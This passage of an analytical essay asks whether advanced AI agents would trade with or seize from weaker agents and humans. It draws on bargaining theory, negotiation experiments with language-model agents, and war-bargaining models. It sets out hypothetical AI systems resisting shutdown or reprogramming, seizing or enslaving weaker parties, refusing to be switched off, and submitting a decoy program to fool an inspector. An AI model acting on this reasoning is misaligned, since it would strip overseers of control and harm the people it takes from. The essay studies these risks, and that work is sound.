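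∫ *d*(1 − *d*) d*d*, from 1/4 to 1, = 9/64.

The gains from trade are 9/64 out of a possible 1/6, or about 84%. The rules prevent 7 of every 16 beneficial sales, but these are the ones that would have produced the smallest gains.

A fairly simple auction studied by the economists Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson achieves this. Both sides submit a sealed price, and if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, the sale takes place at the midpoint. In one equilibrium, B asks for (2/3)*c* + 1/4 and A offers (2/3)*v* + 1/12. If the machine is worth 0.4 to B and 0.6 to A, B asks for about 0.52 and A offers about 0.48, so the sale fails even though there was 0.2 to gain. Neither agent has miscalculated, because an agent that routinely made more generous offers would lose more on other sales than it gained on this one.

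Better reasoning can't remove this loss, because the proof already assumes that both agents reason perfectly. Adding more traders reduces it, because each trader then has less influence over the price, and the share of gains lost falls quickly as the market grows. The loss disappears when the two agents' ranges of possible values don't overlap. If everyone knows that the machine is worth at least 0.6 to A and at most 0.4 to B, they can always trade at 0.5. Agents with very different goals may often be in this position, because some goods will obviously be worth far more to one than to the other.

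### Could an AI prove what it values?

The theorem applies when neither side can check how much the other values the trade. People mostly can't prove what they would pay, but an AI might be able to do so by showing its code, or by letting a trusted program inspect it and certify the result.

Proving the exact value may be a mistake for A, though. Suppose the machine is worth nothing to B, and B can make A one take-it-or-leave-it offer. If B knows only that A's value lies between 0 and 1, B's best price is 1/2, and A will not buy if the machine is worth less than that to it. If A proves that the machine is worth 0.8, B will charge 0.8 and take the entire gain.

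A would do better to prove only that the machine's value to it is between 1/2 and 1, or between 1/4 and 1/2, or between 1/8 and 1/4, and so on. In each case B's best price is the bottom of the range, because raising the price would lose too many sales. A now always buys the machine. If it is worth 0.8 to A, A pays 1/2 as before, and if it is worth 0.4, A pays 1/4 instead of going without. In 2018 the economists Vincent Glode, Christian Opp and Xingtan Zhang proved more generally that an agent that can make checkable partial disclosures chooses ones that lead to efficient trade.

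It is unclear how an AI would produce such a proof. No line of a language model's code specifies how much it values a machine. That value also depends on outside facts, such as whether another seller has made a better offer. And A could build a simple negotiating program that really does place a low value on the machine, and submit that program for inspection instead.

Agents may not trade well even when they know each other's exact values. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues gave agents running on ten language models different amounts of information about one another and told them to maximise their own gains. In one experiment, three buyers and three sellers each submitted a single sealed price. Agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 94.6% of the possible gains when they knew only how the buyers' values and the sellers' costs ranked, but 64.1% when they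 knew the exact figures. For Grok 4.7, the share fell from 97.4% to 62.1%.

The auction still paired buyers and sellers who could gain from trading. But when the agents knew each other's exact costs and values, sellers running on every model asked for prices further above their costs, and buyers running on nine of the ten models bid further below their values. As a result, many bids no longer reached the asking price. The Myerson–Satterthwaite problem can't explain this, because there was no private information left. Each agent seems to have seen how much the other could afford to give up, and tried to get it.

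When pairs of agents haggled over two resources, the effect of knowing each other's exact values depended on the model. It reduced the gains of GPT-6 Sol agents from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum, but raised those of GPT-6 Luna agents from 68.9% to 79.0%. One example with Claude Sonnet 5 shows how an agent can use this information against its partner. When the agents knew each other's order of preference, they swapped two units for two, which was the best possible exchange. When they knew the exact values, one agent got two units for one, which was better for that agent but reduced the total gain to 75% of the maximum.

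Exact information was much more useful when good trades were harder to find. With ten resources, it increased the gains for nine of the ten models. Erdogan and colleagues also tried a mediator that knew both sides' values and looked for the deal with the largest total gain that both would accept. The results were close to the best possible. So A and B may do better by proving their values to a neutral mediator than to each other. The mediator needs proof because both agents would otherwise have a reason to lie.

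### Trade among current AI agents

Experiments in which agents bargain on people's behalf test how well the agents trade but don't test the agents' own motives, because someone else tells them what to buy and sell or the experimenter writes the values into their instructions. The agents in the markets described here also had no way to seize goods, so these experiments can't show whether an agent that could seize them would still choose to trade.

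Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market that the company set up for 69 of its employees in December 2025. Its AI model, Claude, interviewed each employee about what they wanted to sell and buy. An agent with a $100 budget then bargained for them on Slack, and people could not intervene. In the version of the market that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, across more than 500 listed items. One agent bought its owner the same snowboard he already had. The employees then exchanged the actual goods.

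Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market for comparison. In two of the four versions, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of the more capable Claude Opus 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. One broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

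The higher prices only shift gains from buyers to sellers, as when Opus gets $27 more for a bike, but the extra deals can create new gains if both people really wanted them. Participants rated the fairness of deals almost identically for both models, at about 4 on a scale where 4 was the most balanced, so people with the weaker agent apparently didn't notice they were doing worse. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices aggressive sellers had set.

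One purchase came a little closer to showing a motive of the agent's own. An employee told her agent to buy something for itself for under $5, and it chose 19 ping-pong balls for $3. But the agent was still following an instruction, and its choice may reflect what the model had learned to find charming more than any lasting goal.

The follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), was a more controlled test of gains from different tastes. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and briefly told Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then bargained over the books. Since the agents produced nothing, the gains had to come from matching books to readers.

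Participants also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared their rankings with their agents' guesses. Agents agreed with their person about which of two books was better 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Anthropic concluded that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented. When Anthropic repeated the markets dozens of times with different models and instructions, the choice of model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

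Other experiments have the agents trade imaginary goods. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) had GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max bargain with one another as buyers and suppliers with private information, and all 1,440 negotiations ended in agreement. This suggests current models will at least settle, though an agreement can still come late or be very one-sided. In one experiment by Erdogan and colleagues, exact information raised the share of GPT-5.1 negotiations that ended in agreement from 70% to 93.3%, but the agreements divided the gains much less evenly.

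The rules of exchange also affect how much agents gain from trade. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) tested the same four artificial buyers and four sellers under different trading rules. One-to-one bargaining produced prices close to those of a competitive market but left many of the possible gains unrealised.

Some evidence suggests that an agent's manner affects how well it does. In an international competition run by MIT, "warmer" agents got better results against other AI agents, according to MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*. A Yale University analysis used 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models to determine which comes out ahead and why. The university's announcement named neither the models nor the winner, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026).

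An economy requires more than a series of good bargains. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) put 100 language-model agents in a simulation of a lakeside district in Pokhara, Nepal. The agents worked shifts and bought goods, and those who owned businesses could set prices and pay wages. The simulation tracked every rupee over 91 runs. Most runs covered two simulated weeks, and the longest covered 26.

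When tourists arrived 12 times as often, business revenue rose to 4.62 times its earlier level, as 50% more businesses made sales and each earned about three times as much. Total wages rose only 3%, so they fell from 90% of revenue to 20%. Owners repriced only about 0.3% of the 3,981 items on sale. In a textbook economy, workers would receive some of the extra revenue, and prices would rise where demand was highest, so others could see what was worth producing.

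Money given directly to the agents didn't circulate either. Regmi and colleagues gave 5,000 rupees to 20 randomly chosen agents, and 311 simulated hours later they still had 96.7% of it. By two measures, the agents spent only 3–4% of the windfall, whereas human households typically spend 20–50%. Perhaps there was little that these agents wanted to buy. If so, the experiment didn't meet an assumption of trade theory, that each side wants what the other has.

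The design of the simulation may also explain part of the result. The menus came with preset prices, and agents used the price-changing tool only about 18 times in a run of some 28,000 tool calls. Regmi and colleagues did not test whether reminding owners that they could raise wages would have changed this. Switching to another language model changed every outcome they measured, including the distribution of wealth, but removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economic outcomes.

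## When the stronger agent does better by taking

According to premise 2, both agents would lose more through conquest than they would gain from it beyond what a deal would bring. That may well be true when the two are about equally strong. But if A is much stronger than B, A may lose very little by taking B's metal, and then it needs some other reason to trade.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares modelled this mathematically. Their universe is divided into regions, where an agent can take actions that consume or produce resources. The agent cares about some regions and is indifferent to others. They prove that if the agent can extract a net surplus from a region it is indifferent to, and the surplus would let it do better elsewhere, then every optimal plan interferes with that region. Caring slightly about the region doesn't prevent this if the gain elsewhere is larger than anything the agent could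 lose in that region. In this model, A trades with B only as long as trade yields more than force.

Plenty of metal elsewhere doesn't protect B, because A could mine the asteroids and take B's metal as well. A leaves B alone only if A would lose more than it gained by taking the metal.

The model assumes an agent that can find the best plan, and it treats other agents as part of the environment, so we can learn little from it about what B or its allies could do to make seizure less worthwhile. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) examined the related claim that power is useful for a wide range of final goals. He found at least some truth in the claim but thinks it may be of little use for prediction, because an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they give.

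### Comparative advantage and the cost of keeping B running

In the earlier example of steel and chips, A was better than B at making both but still gained 4 units of steel and 2 chips from ten hours of trade. A gives up 2 units of steel for each chip it makes, so this gain is worth 8 units of steel to it. Suppose B uses as much electricity as A. If A switched B off and ran a second copy of itself on that electricity, the copy could make 60 units of steel in ten hours. A would therefore do better by replacing B than by trading with it, unless seizing the power supply took resources worth more than 52 units of steel. If seizure took no resources, A would prefer trade only if B used less than about 13% as much electricity as A.

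*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), an essay by Yudkowsky, applies this reasoning to humans. Superintelligences that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would have to give up about 0.000000045% of its energy to keep the Earth lit. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault doesn't give people $77 just because he can afford to. Even if an Oreo cookie were worth $77 to him, he wouldn't pay that much, because he can buy one for less elsewhere. To trade for sunlight, humans would likewise have to use it to make something a superintelligence values, and do so more efficiently than the superintelligence could. Yudkowsky points out that comparative advantage didn't keep horses from the glue factory once there were cars, because a horse's work can be worth less than its hay.

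A reply, *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, agrees about the horses but argues that comparative advantage doesn't apply to them, because they could never refuse to work for their owners. A dictator who conquered Portugal would still divide the work efficiently between England and Portugal, but the dictator would decide whether the Portuguese benefited.

A conqueror may want labour as well as land. If A can force B to work, it can take all 20 chips that B makes in ten hours, which are worth 40 units of steel to A. If B uses half as much electricity as A, replacing B is worth 30 units to A, forcing it to work is worth 40, and trading with it is worth only 8. If B uses a tenth as much electricity as A, replacing it is worth only 6, but forcing it to work is still worth 40. Efficiency may therefore make B less likely to be switched off, but it doesn't by itself give A a reason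 to trade with B instead of forcing it to work.

A might also have a modest goal and not want the little that B has. Yudkowsky doubts that this would protect anyone for long. If OpenAI built an AI that went to live in the woods with a small solar panel and bothered no one, he argues, the company would call it a failure and build another. An easygoing AI might also create a more ambitious one to do its work, since that could take the least effort. So B could still be in danger from A's successor or from an AI that A creates.

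### Why people don't trade with ants

Katja Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, argues that ants could do useful work for us that we can't get by force. They could clean the insides of pipes, chase other insects off crops and carry glue into cracks, but by force we can only kill them and take their dirt and crumbs. Grace is answering a common argument that advanced AI wouldn't trade with humans, just as humans don't trade with ants. The argument seems to imply that ants have nothing to offer, and that we could just take it if they did, which she thinks is mostly wrong.

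Grace estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about 2 kg of food a day and might work for $5 worth of sugar. The speed at which a colony strips a carcass suggests it could move about 70 grams a day, probably enough to clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria. A person charges around $35 an hour for light cleaning.

On her account, we don't hire ants because we can't tell them what we want or what we would give them in return. They may also lack the memory to keep a promise they made five minutes ago. The communication barrier wouldn't stop AI systems from trading with us, because they can talk to us. Even someone with no useful skills can offer to get out of the way. For example, if ants understood that leaving the house would get them a plate of honey in the garden, both sides would gain.

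Being able to communicate does not ensure that the stronger agent will trade. People communicate well enough with dogs and horses to train them, but they usually own these animals and breed them for usefulness. Slave owners could talk to the people they enslaved. Ants, besides being unable to talk to us, can't plan a cleaning job or notice when it has gone wrong, and humans may have similar trouble with tasks that an advanced AI needs done. Some workers also cause losses greater than the value of their work. If B's work is worth 8 units a day to A, but there is a 1% chance each day that B sabotages something worth 1,000, A loses 2 units a day on average by employing B.

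Grace concedes that AI will probably be able to do everything humans do eventually, which would make us less useful to it than ants could be to us. But she thinks AI may become very powerful before then, so humans could keep some niche uses for a while.

Two AIs can presumably communicate, so B can at least make A an offer. If driving B off a site would use up 5 tonnes of A's metal, A does better by giving B any smaller amount to leave. However, A may refuse if doing so would encourage others to occupy sites that A wants.

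### Sanctions, rivals and a single ruler

Thompson asks what might restrain a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare. In his model, it wants zinc to make paperclips and can either buy the zinc from its human owners or steal it. He considers four settings in which the humans have different means of defending themselves.

In the mildest setting, a government can punish theft. Suppose that buying the zinc is worth 5 to the superintelligence, stealing it unpunished is worth 100, and stealing it and being punished is worth −50. It will buy the zinc if it expects to be punished. But the humans will punish a theft only if they lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it. If they lose 40 from a theft and 30 from punishing it, the threat is credible. If they lose only 20 from the theft, they will tolerate it, so the superintelligence can keep stealing amounts too small to be worth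 punishing.

If A robs B, B may be too weak to punish A, so the punishment would have to come from someone else. Thompson's humans suffer the theft themselves, so they have a direct reason to punish it. A third party that lost nothing would need another reason, such as fear of being robbed next.

In the next setting, no government can punish the superintelligence, but equally strong rivals control neighbouring areas and humans can move their production there. Each round, the superintelligence can trade, steal everything or "skim", which means taking little enough that the humans stay. Let *S* be its payoff from taking everything once, *T* its payoff from skimming each round, and *s* what is left for it each round after a full seizure. With a discount factor *δ*, skimming forever is worth

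*T* + *δT* + *δ*²*T* + … = *T*/(1 − *δ*),

and seizing everything now is worth

*S* + *δs* + *δ*²*s* + … = *S* + *δs*/(1 − *δ*).

Skimming is at least as good if *T*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *S* + *δs*/(1 − *δ*). Multiplying both sides by 1 − *δ* gives *T* ≥ *S* − *δ*(*S* − *s*), and therefore

*δ* ≥ (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*).

If *S* = 100, *T* = 40 and *s* = 10, skimming is worth at least as much as seizure only when the discount factor is at least 60/90, or 2/3. At 0.8, skimming is worth 200 and seizure 140, but at 0.5, skimming is worth 80 and seizure 110.

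The superintelligence never trades in this setting. Thompson assumes that paying for zinc is worth less to it than either skimming or what remains after a seizure. If trade is worth 5 a round, trading forever is worth only 25 at a discount factor of 0.8. A patient superintelligence therefore leaves the humans alive and productive, but it takes from them without paying rather than cooperating.

Competition between rivals can improve the terms for the weaker side, but it also makes seizure more tempting. If the humans would leave if the superintelligence took more than 20 a round, and the other numbers stayed the same, the superintelligence would need a discount factor of at least 0.89 to refrain from seizure.

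This protects B only if B can leave. A program might move to another host in minutes, but a mine can't move. The other strong agents must also be willing to take B in and not collude with A.

Thompson then considers a case without rivals, in which the humans are trapped under a single ruler. He takes from the economist Mancur Olson the idea that such a ruler has a lasting stake in what its subjects produce. People who expect to lose everything have no reason to produce much, so seizing everything today leaves less to take tomorrow. The superintelligence can therefore do better by taxing them. The formula is the same, except that *T* now stands for the tax, and the superintelligence again never trades.

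A ruler might even limit its own power to raise its income. Suppose a believable cap on taxes led the humans to produce more, raising the ruler's income from 40 to 55 a round. The ruler would then need a discount factor of only one half to prefer taxing to seizure. Thompson applies the same logic to enslavement, arguing that a patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education if doing so increased what it could extract, and would have no reason for gratuitous cruelty.

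He also expects a superintelligence to be patient, since it has no natural lifespan and can be backed up. But the discount factor also depends on the chance that the arrangement continues. If A thinks there is a 40% chance each round that someone will shut it down or take B away, its discount factor can't exceed 0.6. With the numbers above, A would seize everything now, however much it cared about the future.

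Thompson's ruler also depends on people choosing to work. If B is a program, A may be able to copy it, alter the copy so that it doesn't object, and run that instead. B couldn't then protect itself by threatening to produce less, and A might lose little or nothing by seizing B.

### Payment in advance

In Thompson's last setting, the superintelligence has only one chance to take anything and no stake in what comes later. It will steal any large surplus the humans produce, so they produce only enough to live on and offer to make more if it pays them first. Thompson borrows this solution from the economist Peter Leeson's study of bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

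Suppose the humans now have so little to steal that theft is worth only 2 to the superintelligence, while ignoring them and using its time elsewhere is worth 4, and buying a large amount of zinc is worth 5. Because it pays now and receives the zinc later, the purchase is worth 5*β*, where *β* is its discount factor for the wait. It pays in advance if 5*β* ≥ 4, so *β* must be at least 0.8. Otherwise it ignores the humans, and they stay poor.

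This is real trade, unlike skimming and taxation. Thompson concludes that cooperation with a far stronger agent doesn't require shared goals, equal strength, repeated dealings or outside enforcement. Between two AIs, A may therefore pay B if it wants something from B that doesn't exist yet, such as next month's chips.

This argument has two gaps, though. In the model, the superintelligence can't take its payment back once the humans have delivered the zinc. The argument therefore applies better to payments that B uses up at once, such as electricity, than to metal that A could reclaim. Thompson also assumes that the humans keep their promise because the superintelligence would otherwise take what little they have. If B would lose more by making the chips than by having everything it has left taken, it does better to use the electricity and make nothing.

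### If someone else can do B's work

All of these arrangements assume that A gets less without B. Thompson defends this assumption with comparative advantage. He says a superintelligence might have better uses for its processing power than making zinc, such as interstellar engineering, so it would leave the zinc to humans. But it might also build simple zinc-making machines that need less land and energy than humans do.

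Suppose A can seize B's site, install such machines and get *r* from them each round. Then *r* replaces *s* in the formula. With *S* = 100 and *T* = 40, A needs the following discount factor to leave B in place.

| What A gets each round after replacing B (*r*) | Discount factor A needs to keep B |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 25 | 0.80 |
| 30 | 0.86 |
| 39 | 0.98 |
| 40 or more | None below 1 is enough |

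Once the machines bring in as much as taxing B does, no amount of patience on A's part protects B, and more patience may even hurt it. For example, if A must first spend 200 to build machines that bring in 50 a round, A keeps B when its discount factor is below about 0.93 and replaces B when the factor is higher. This is because replacing B is a large investment with slow returns, which a patient agent is more willing to make.

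Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient superintelligence, which wouldn't need to steal but might still harm humans as a side effect, for example through pollution. He suggests that humans could pay it to stop, and that the larger the harm, the more reason they would have to find a way. But to pay it, they would need something the superintelligence wants, can't make more easily itself and can't simply take.

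B's bargaining position may depend on knowing something that A doesn't, or on having skills that A can't reproduce. B would lose those advantages if A obtained a copy of B's software. So B has a strong reason to keep its software secret, even though showing it to A might help the two reach a deal.

### Property and contract rights for AI

Laws that protect the weaker party's property could make trade worth more than seizure. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that humans should grant advanced AIs the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. Corporations, which are also non-human agents with goals of their own, already have these rights.

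They begin with present law, under which an AI belongs to the company that made it. An AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth less to the owner than a replacement with an 80% overlap, so the owner has good reason to shut it down or reprogram it. The AI has reason to resist, because either would keep it from reaching its goal. Each side expects the other to act against it, and does best by striking first. In their model, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both sides attack.

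Salib and Goldstein reject two solutions that may seem more obvious. Threatening to punish an AI has little effect if it already expects to be shut down. A right not to be shut down might not work either, because humans can't credibly promise to respect it as AI becomes more capable. Such a right also mostly transfers value between the two sides, so whether it brings peace depends on how much each had to gain from fighting.

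Contracts can make both sides better off. For example, humans might give an AI computing power in exchange for a cancer treatment. Courts can enforce small exchanges like this, but they can't enforce a contract not to destroy each other, since no one would be left to sue if either side broke it. As small exchanges add up, each side has more to lose from a war. If attacking is worth 100 to one side but ends all trade, and that side's discount factor is 0.95, it prefers peace as long as trade brings it more than 5 a round.

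Property rights let AIs keep what they earn. They also make fines possible, since an AI can't pay a fine if it owns nothing. Salib and Goldstein therefore think that rights would have to come before most legal duties for AI.

One objection to giving AIs these rights is that an AI could use its earnings to become more powerful and then attack. Salib and Goldstein reply that where the rights would affect an AI's behaviour at all, the expected effect is beneficial. They add that the law could punish AIs for building up too much power, but this would work only while someone is still strong enough to enforce it.

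Another objection is that AIs will eventually have no use for human work. One reply is that humans may remain better at some valuable tasks for longer than many people expect, and may keep a comparative advantage even after that. The objection about upkeep has less force if courts protect people's land and energy, because an AI then can't take those resources and use them to replace people. But the argument then depends on the courts, and secure property doesn't guarantee that anyone will want to buy what its owner makes.

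Salib and Goldstein restrict their argument to AIs of "moderate power", which humans can't reliably control and which can't reliably defeat humans. They say a much stronger system might need nothing from us and risk nothing by attacking. Their main model also treats humanity as a single player. In practice, a company that reprograms its AI gets most of the benefit, while everyone bears the risk of a conflict. They rely on the law to coordinate people, at least by giving them a shared expectation of what others will do.

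Such a system could give B ownership of its chips and the ability to refuse to sell them to A, both of which the argument from comparative advantage assumes. Under present law, if A took the chips, the right to sue would belong to B's owner, not to B. Giving B that right would help only if the courts, perhaps with the support of other AIs, could make A obey.

### When the stronger agent can't control its helpers

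In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Gans (2017) suggests a reason why an AI might never become strong enough to take everything. He starts with a "jungle" model, in which any agent can take whatever weaker agents have without using up resources. If a paperclip AI is the strongest agent and always wants more resources, it takes everything. If becoming stronger uses up resources, the AI still becomes as strong as possible when each increase in strength brings in more than it uses.

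Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by creating other AIs with specialised goals, and that it can gain power only through an AI that specialises in gaining power. The specialist would become stronger than the paperclip AI and have a different goal. It would spend all the resources on gaining more power, leaving none for paperclips. A paperclip AI that foresees this doesn't create the specialist, for the same reason that humans worry about creating a paperclip AI.

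It does create research AIs, because they have no power of their own and it can withhold resources from them. The research AIs don't create a power specialist either, since they would face the same problem. All these AIs therefore stay too weak to take anything, and get their resources through voluntary trade.

Gans argues that even if the paperclip AI gave the specialist the goal of handing over whatever it seizes, the specialist could never be certain its job was done. It might keep gaining power in case its maker needed more, and refuse to let anyone switch it off.

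This reply seems weaker if the paperclip AI is willing to take a risk, because the specialist then doesn't have to be perfectly controllable to be worth creating. Suppose the AI has 50 tonnes of metal, and a loyal specialist would bring it all 100, while a disloyal one would leave it with nothing. If the AI values metal in proportion to the amount, it creates the specialist once it is more than 50% confident of its loyalty. If it values metal at the square root of the amount, it needs to be about 71% confident.

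Gans acknowledges that the result depends on how AIs improve. If an AI can become more powerful while remaining a single agent with the same goal, the argument fails, and the paperclip AI may take everything. VoxEU's *AI and the paperclip problem* adds that the greater risk may be that a human builds an AI whose goal is to gain power. Thompson assumes that his superintelligence can control its helpers because he wants to examine the harder case.

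B is protected under Gans's argument only while A is still deciding whether to become stronger. If A can already overpower B, it doesn't need a dangerous helper. If A holds back but another agent doesn't, A may end up as the weaker party.

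## Why rational agents may still fight

When neither A nor B can take everything without losing much in the process, they still have to settle who gets how much. According to premise 3, they usually will, because fighting destroys part of what they are fighting over. But states have often gone to war knowing that it would do them serious harm. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked what could stop two fully rational sides from finding a deal that both would prefer to fighting.

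### The bargaining range

Suppose A would win a war over the 100 tonnes of metal with probability 0.7. The winner gets all of it, and each side loses the equivalent of 10 tonnes by fighting. War is then worth 70 − 10 = 60 tonnes to A and 30 − 10 = 20 tonnes to B. Any split that gives A between 60 and 80 tonnes is therefore better for both than war.

This set of divisions is the bargaining range. If *p* is A's chance of winning, and *c*_A and *c*_B are the two sides' losses from fighting as shares of the metal, A's share can lie anywhere between *p* − *c*_A and *p* + *c*_B. The width of the range equals their combined losses, *c*_A + *c*_B, or 20 tonnes here. A change in *p* moves the range without closing it. If the agents were equally strong, for example, A's share could be anywhere from 40 to 60 tonnes.

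So one side's expectation of gain isn't enough to explain a war. If A now holds 50 tonnes, it expects to gain from war, but it would still rather have 65 tonnes without one. The model assumes that neither agent likes gambling for its own sake, that they can divide the metal as finely as they like, and that they agree on the odds. It also excludes goals that rule out compromise, such as pure rivalry.

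### Disagreement about who would win

Now suppose A estimates its chance of winning at 0.9 and B estimates its own at 0.4. A demands at least 80 tonnes and B at least 30. Their demands add up to 110, so no deal is possible. In general, no deal is possible when the two estimates add up to more than 1 + *c*_A + *c*_B. Here they add up to 1.3, and the limit is 1.2.

The two estimates can't both be right. Fearon argues that rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate, so a disagreement this large means that A and B know different things or that at least one is reasoning badly. Perhaps A has found a flaw in B's defences, or B has machines that A hasn't seen. But each should realise that the other may know something it doesn't. Whatever the true odds, peace would save 20 tonnes, so both could gain by sharing what they know.

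Agents may not share information that would prevent a war, because each also wants a larger share of the metal. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 tonnes, and both know that A would win a war for all of it with probability 0.7. A doesn't know whether war would cost B 5 tonnes or 25, and thinks both equally likely. B would give up at most 75 tonnes if its cost is 5, and 95 if its cost is 25. If A can make one final demand, B will accept a demand for 75 in either case. A demand for 95 succeeds half the time and otherwise leads to a war worth 60 tonnes to A, so it is worth 77.5 on average. A therefore demands 95 and accepts an even chance of war.

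B could tell A that war would cost it only 5 tonnes. But it would say this even if the true figure were 25, because it would keep 25 tonnes if A believed it and only 5 if A didn't. A therefore learns nothing from the statement. In July 1914, Russian officials warned that they would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, but the German foreign secretary expected "some blustering in St. Petersburg". To convince A, B would have to do something that it wouldn't do if its costs were high, such as spending more than 20 tonnes on mobilising. Fearon notes that such signals often work because they create a real risk of war.

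An agent may also have reason to hide its strength. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were confident of beating Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at about even. Japan had better intelligence about both armies. If Japan had told the Russians how it planned to win, they might have been more willing to compromise, but the plan would have been less likely to work.

*War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions, such as private information, are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining a particular war is much like explaining why a coin landed heads. In the example, A makes the same demand whatever B's costs are, and whether war follows depends on B's actual costs.

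### When power is shifting

War can also break out when both sides agree about everything. Suppose 100 tonnes of new metal arrive every year, and the winner of a war gets all of it from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, the whole supply is worth 100/(1 − 0.9) = 1,000 tonnes today. A's chance of winning is 0.7 this year, but new hardware will raise it to 0.9 next year and keep it there. Each side still loses 10 tonnes by fighting.

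If B fights now, it can expect 0.3 × 1,000 − 10 = 290 tonnes. Next year, war will be worth only 0.1 × 1,000 − 10 = 90 to B, and A will have no reason to offer it more than that. The most A can do for B in the meantime is to let it have all of this year's metal. Peace is therefore worth at most

100 + 0.9 × 90 = 181

to B, so B fights now.

Both sides would prefer some deals to war. For example, 30 tonnes a year would be worth 300 to B, and the other 70 would be worth 700 to A, which expects only 690 from war. But B can't rely on A to keep its promise, because next year A could demand 91 tonnes a year and B would do no better by fighting. This is a commitment problem, and it can arise even when each side understands the other's motives. As Fearon points out, the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked.

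The general condition follows from the same comparison. Let *p*₁ be A's chance of winning now, *p*₂ its chance from next year on, *δ* the discount factor and *c* B's cost of fighting as a fraction of one year's metal. Assuming that war would still be worth something to B next year, B prefers to fight now if

(1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *δ*) − *c* > 1 + *δ*[(1 − *p*₂)/(1 − *δ*) − *c*].

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *δ* and simplifying gives

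*δp*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − *δ*)².

With the numbers above, B fights if it expects A's chance to rise from 0.7 to more than about 0.78.

The speed of the change matters as well as its size. If A's chance rose from 0.7 to 0.9 in twenty yearly steps of one percentage point, A could compensate B for each step. In the first year it would have to leave B 38 tonnes instead of 29. A sudden jump is more dangerous because A can't hand over next year's metal today. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that the same mechanism causes several kinds of conflict. Bargaining breaks down when one side's power grows more in a single period than the surplus from peace can cover.

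The deal itself can also shift power. If A and B are dividing computing hardware instead of metal, the agent that gets more of it may be strong enough to demand more in the next round. A small concession may then lead to much larger losses later.

### First strikes, defences and indivisible goods

An advantage to striking first creates another commitment problem. Suppose A would win with probability 0.85 if it attacked first, but only 0.6 if B did. A then needs 75 tonnes to prefer peace to attacking first, and B needs 30. Together they need 105 tonnes, more than the 100 available, so no agreement holds without someone to enforce it. Expecting to meet again doesn't help much if the victim of the first strike won't survive to retaliate. Fearon thinks advantages this large are rare between states, and that smaller ones mostly make other problems worse by narrowing the range of divisions both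 sides would accept. If A's chances were 0.75 and 0.65, its share could still lie between 65 and 75 tonnes.

Powell adds that staying armed can use up more resources than fighting. Suppose each agent must use 10 tonnes of metal a year on defences for as long as both survive, while the winner of a war would need none. Over time, the defences use up metal worth 200 tonnes today, which leaves 800 to share. But A has a 0.7 chance of winning, so A expects 690 from war and B expects 290, and they would need 980 between them to prefer peace. If they could both disarm and trust each other not to rearm, they would have no reason to fight.

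The last of Fearon's three causes is an indivisible good. If only one agent can control a particular reactor, no split may fall within the bargaining range. Fearon doubts that this explains many wars, since the sides can usually make side payments, take turns or draw lots, as Mafia dons have done to allocate construction contracts. Powell goes further and treats indivisibility as a commitment problem because, as with the earlier coin toss for the metal, both sides would prefer a lottery to a war with the same odds if they could trust the loser to accept the result.

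### Goldstein on war between AI and humanity

Goldstein applies this model to AI systems whose goals conflict with ours, and argues that the usual causes of war would be especially strong. AI capabilities are hard to measure, and a score on a multiple-choice test doesn't show how likely a system is to win a war. There would be no earlier wars between humans and AI to learn from, and the weapons might be new. It is also difficult to tell from examining an AI system how it will pursue its goals. AI and humans might draw different conclusions from the same evidence, and people used to obedient software might badly overestimate their own chances. Bluffing may also have a larger effect than usual because there is already so much uncertainty.

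Goldstein also expects AI systems to become more powerful, possibly in sudden jumps. They might gain abilities unexpectedly when developers train them with more data and computation, or they might improve themselves. Two obvious subjects for negotiation are whether an AI may improve itself and whether humans may keep an off-switch, and a concession on either would directly shift power. Goldstein sees little room for compromise on either, since even limited self-improvement makes the AI somewhat stronger.

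Goldstein's last concern is about focal points, which are solutions that stand out to everyone, so people can coordinate on them without talking. When the economist Thomas Schelling asked people to name the same positive number independently, they tended to choose 1. Schelling argued that combatants limit wars in a similar way, by not crossing conspicuous lines such as a coast or the first use of poison gas. Goldstein represents the choice with these payoffs, listing the row player's first.

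| | Other side fights a total war | Other side fights a limited war |
|---|---|---|
| Fight a total war | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| Fight a limited war | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

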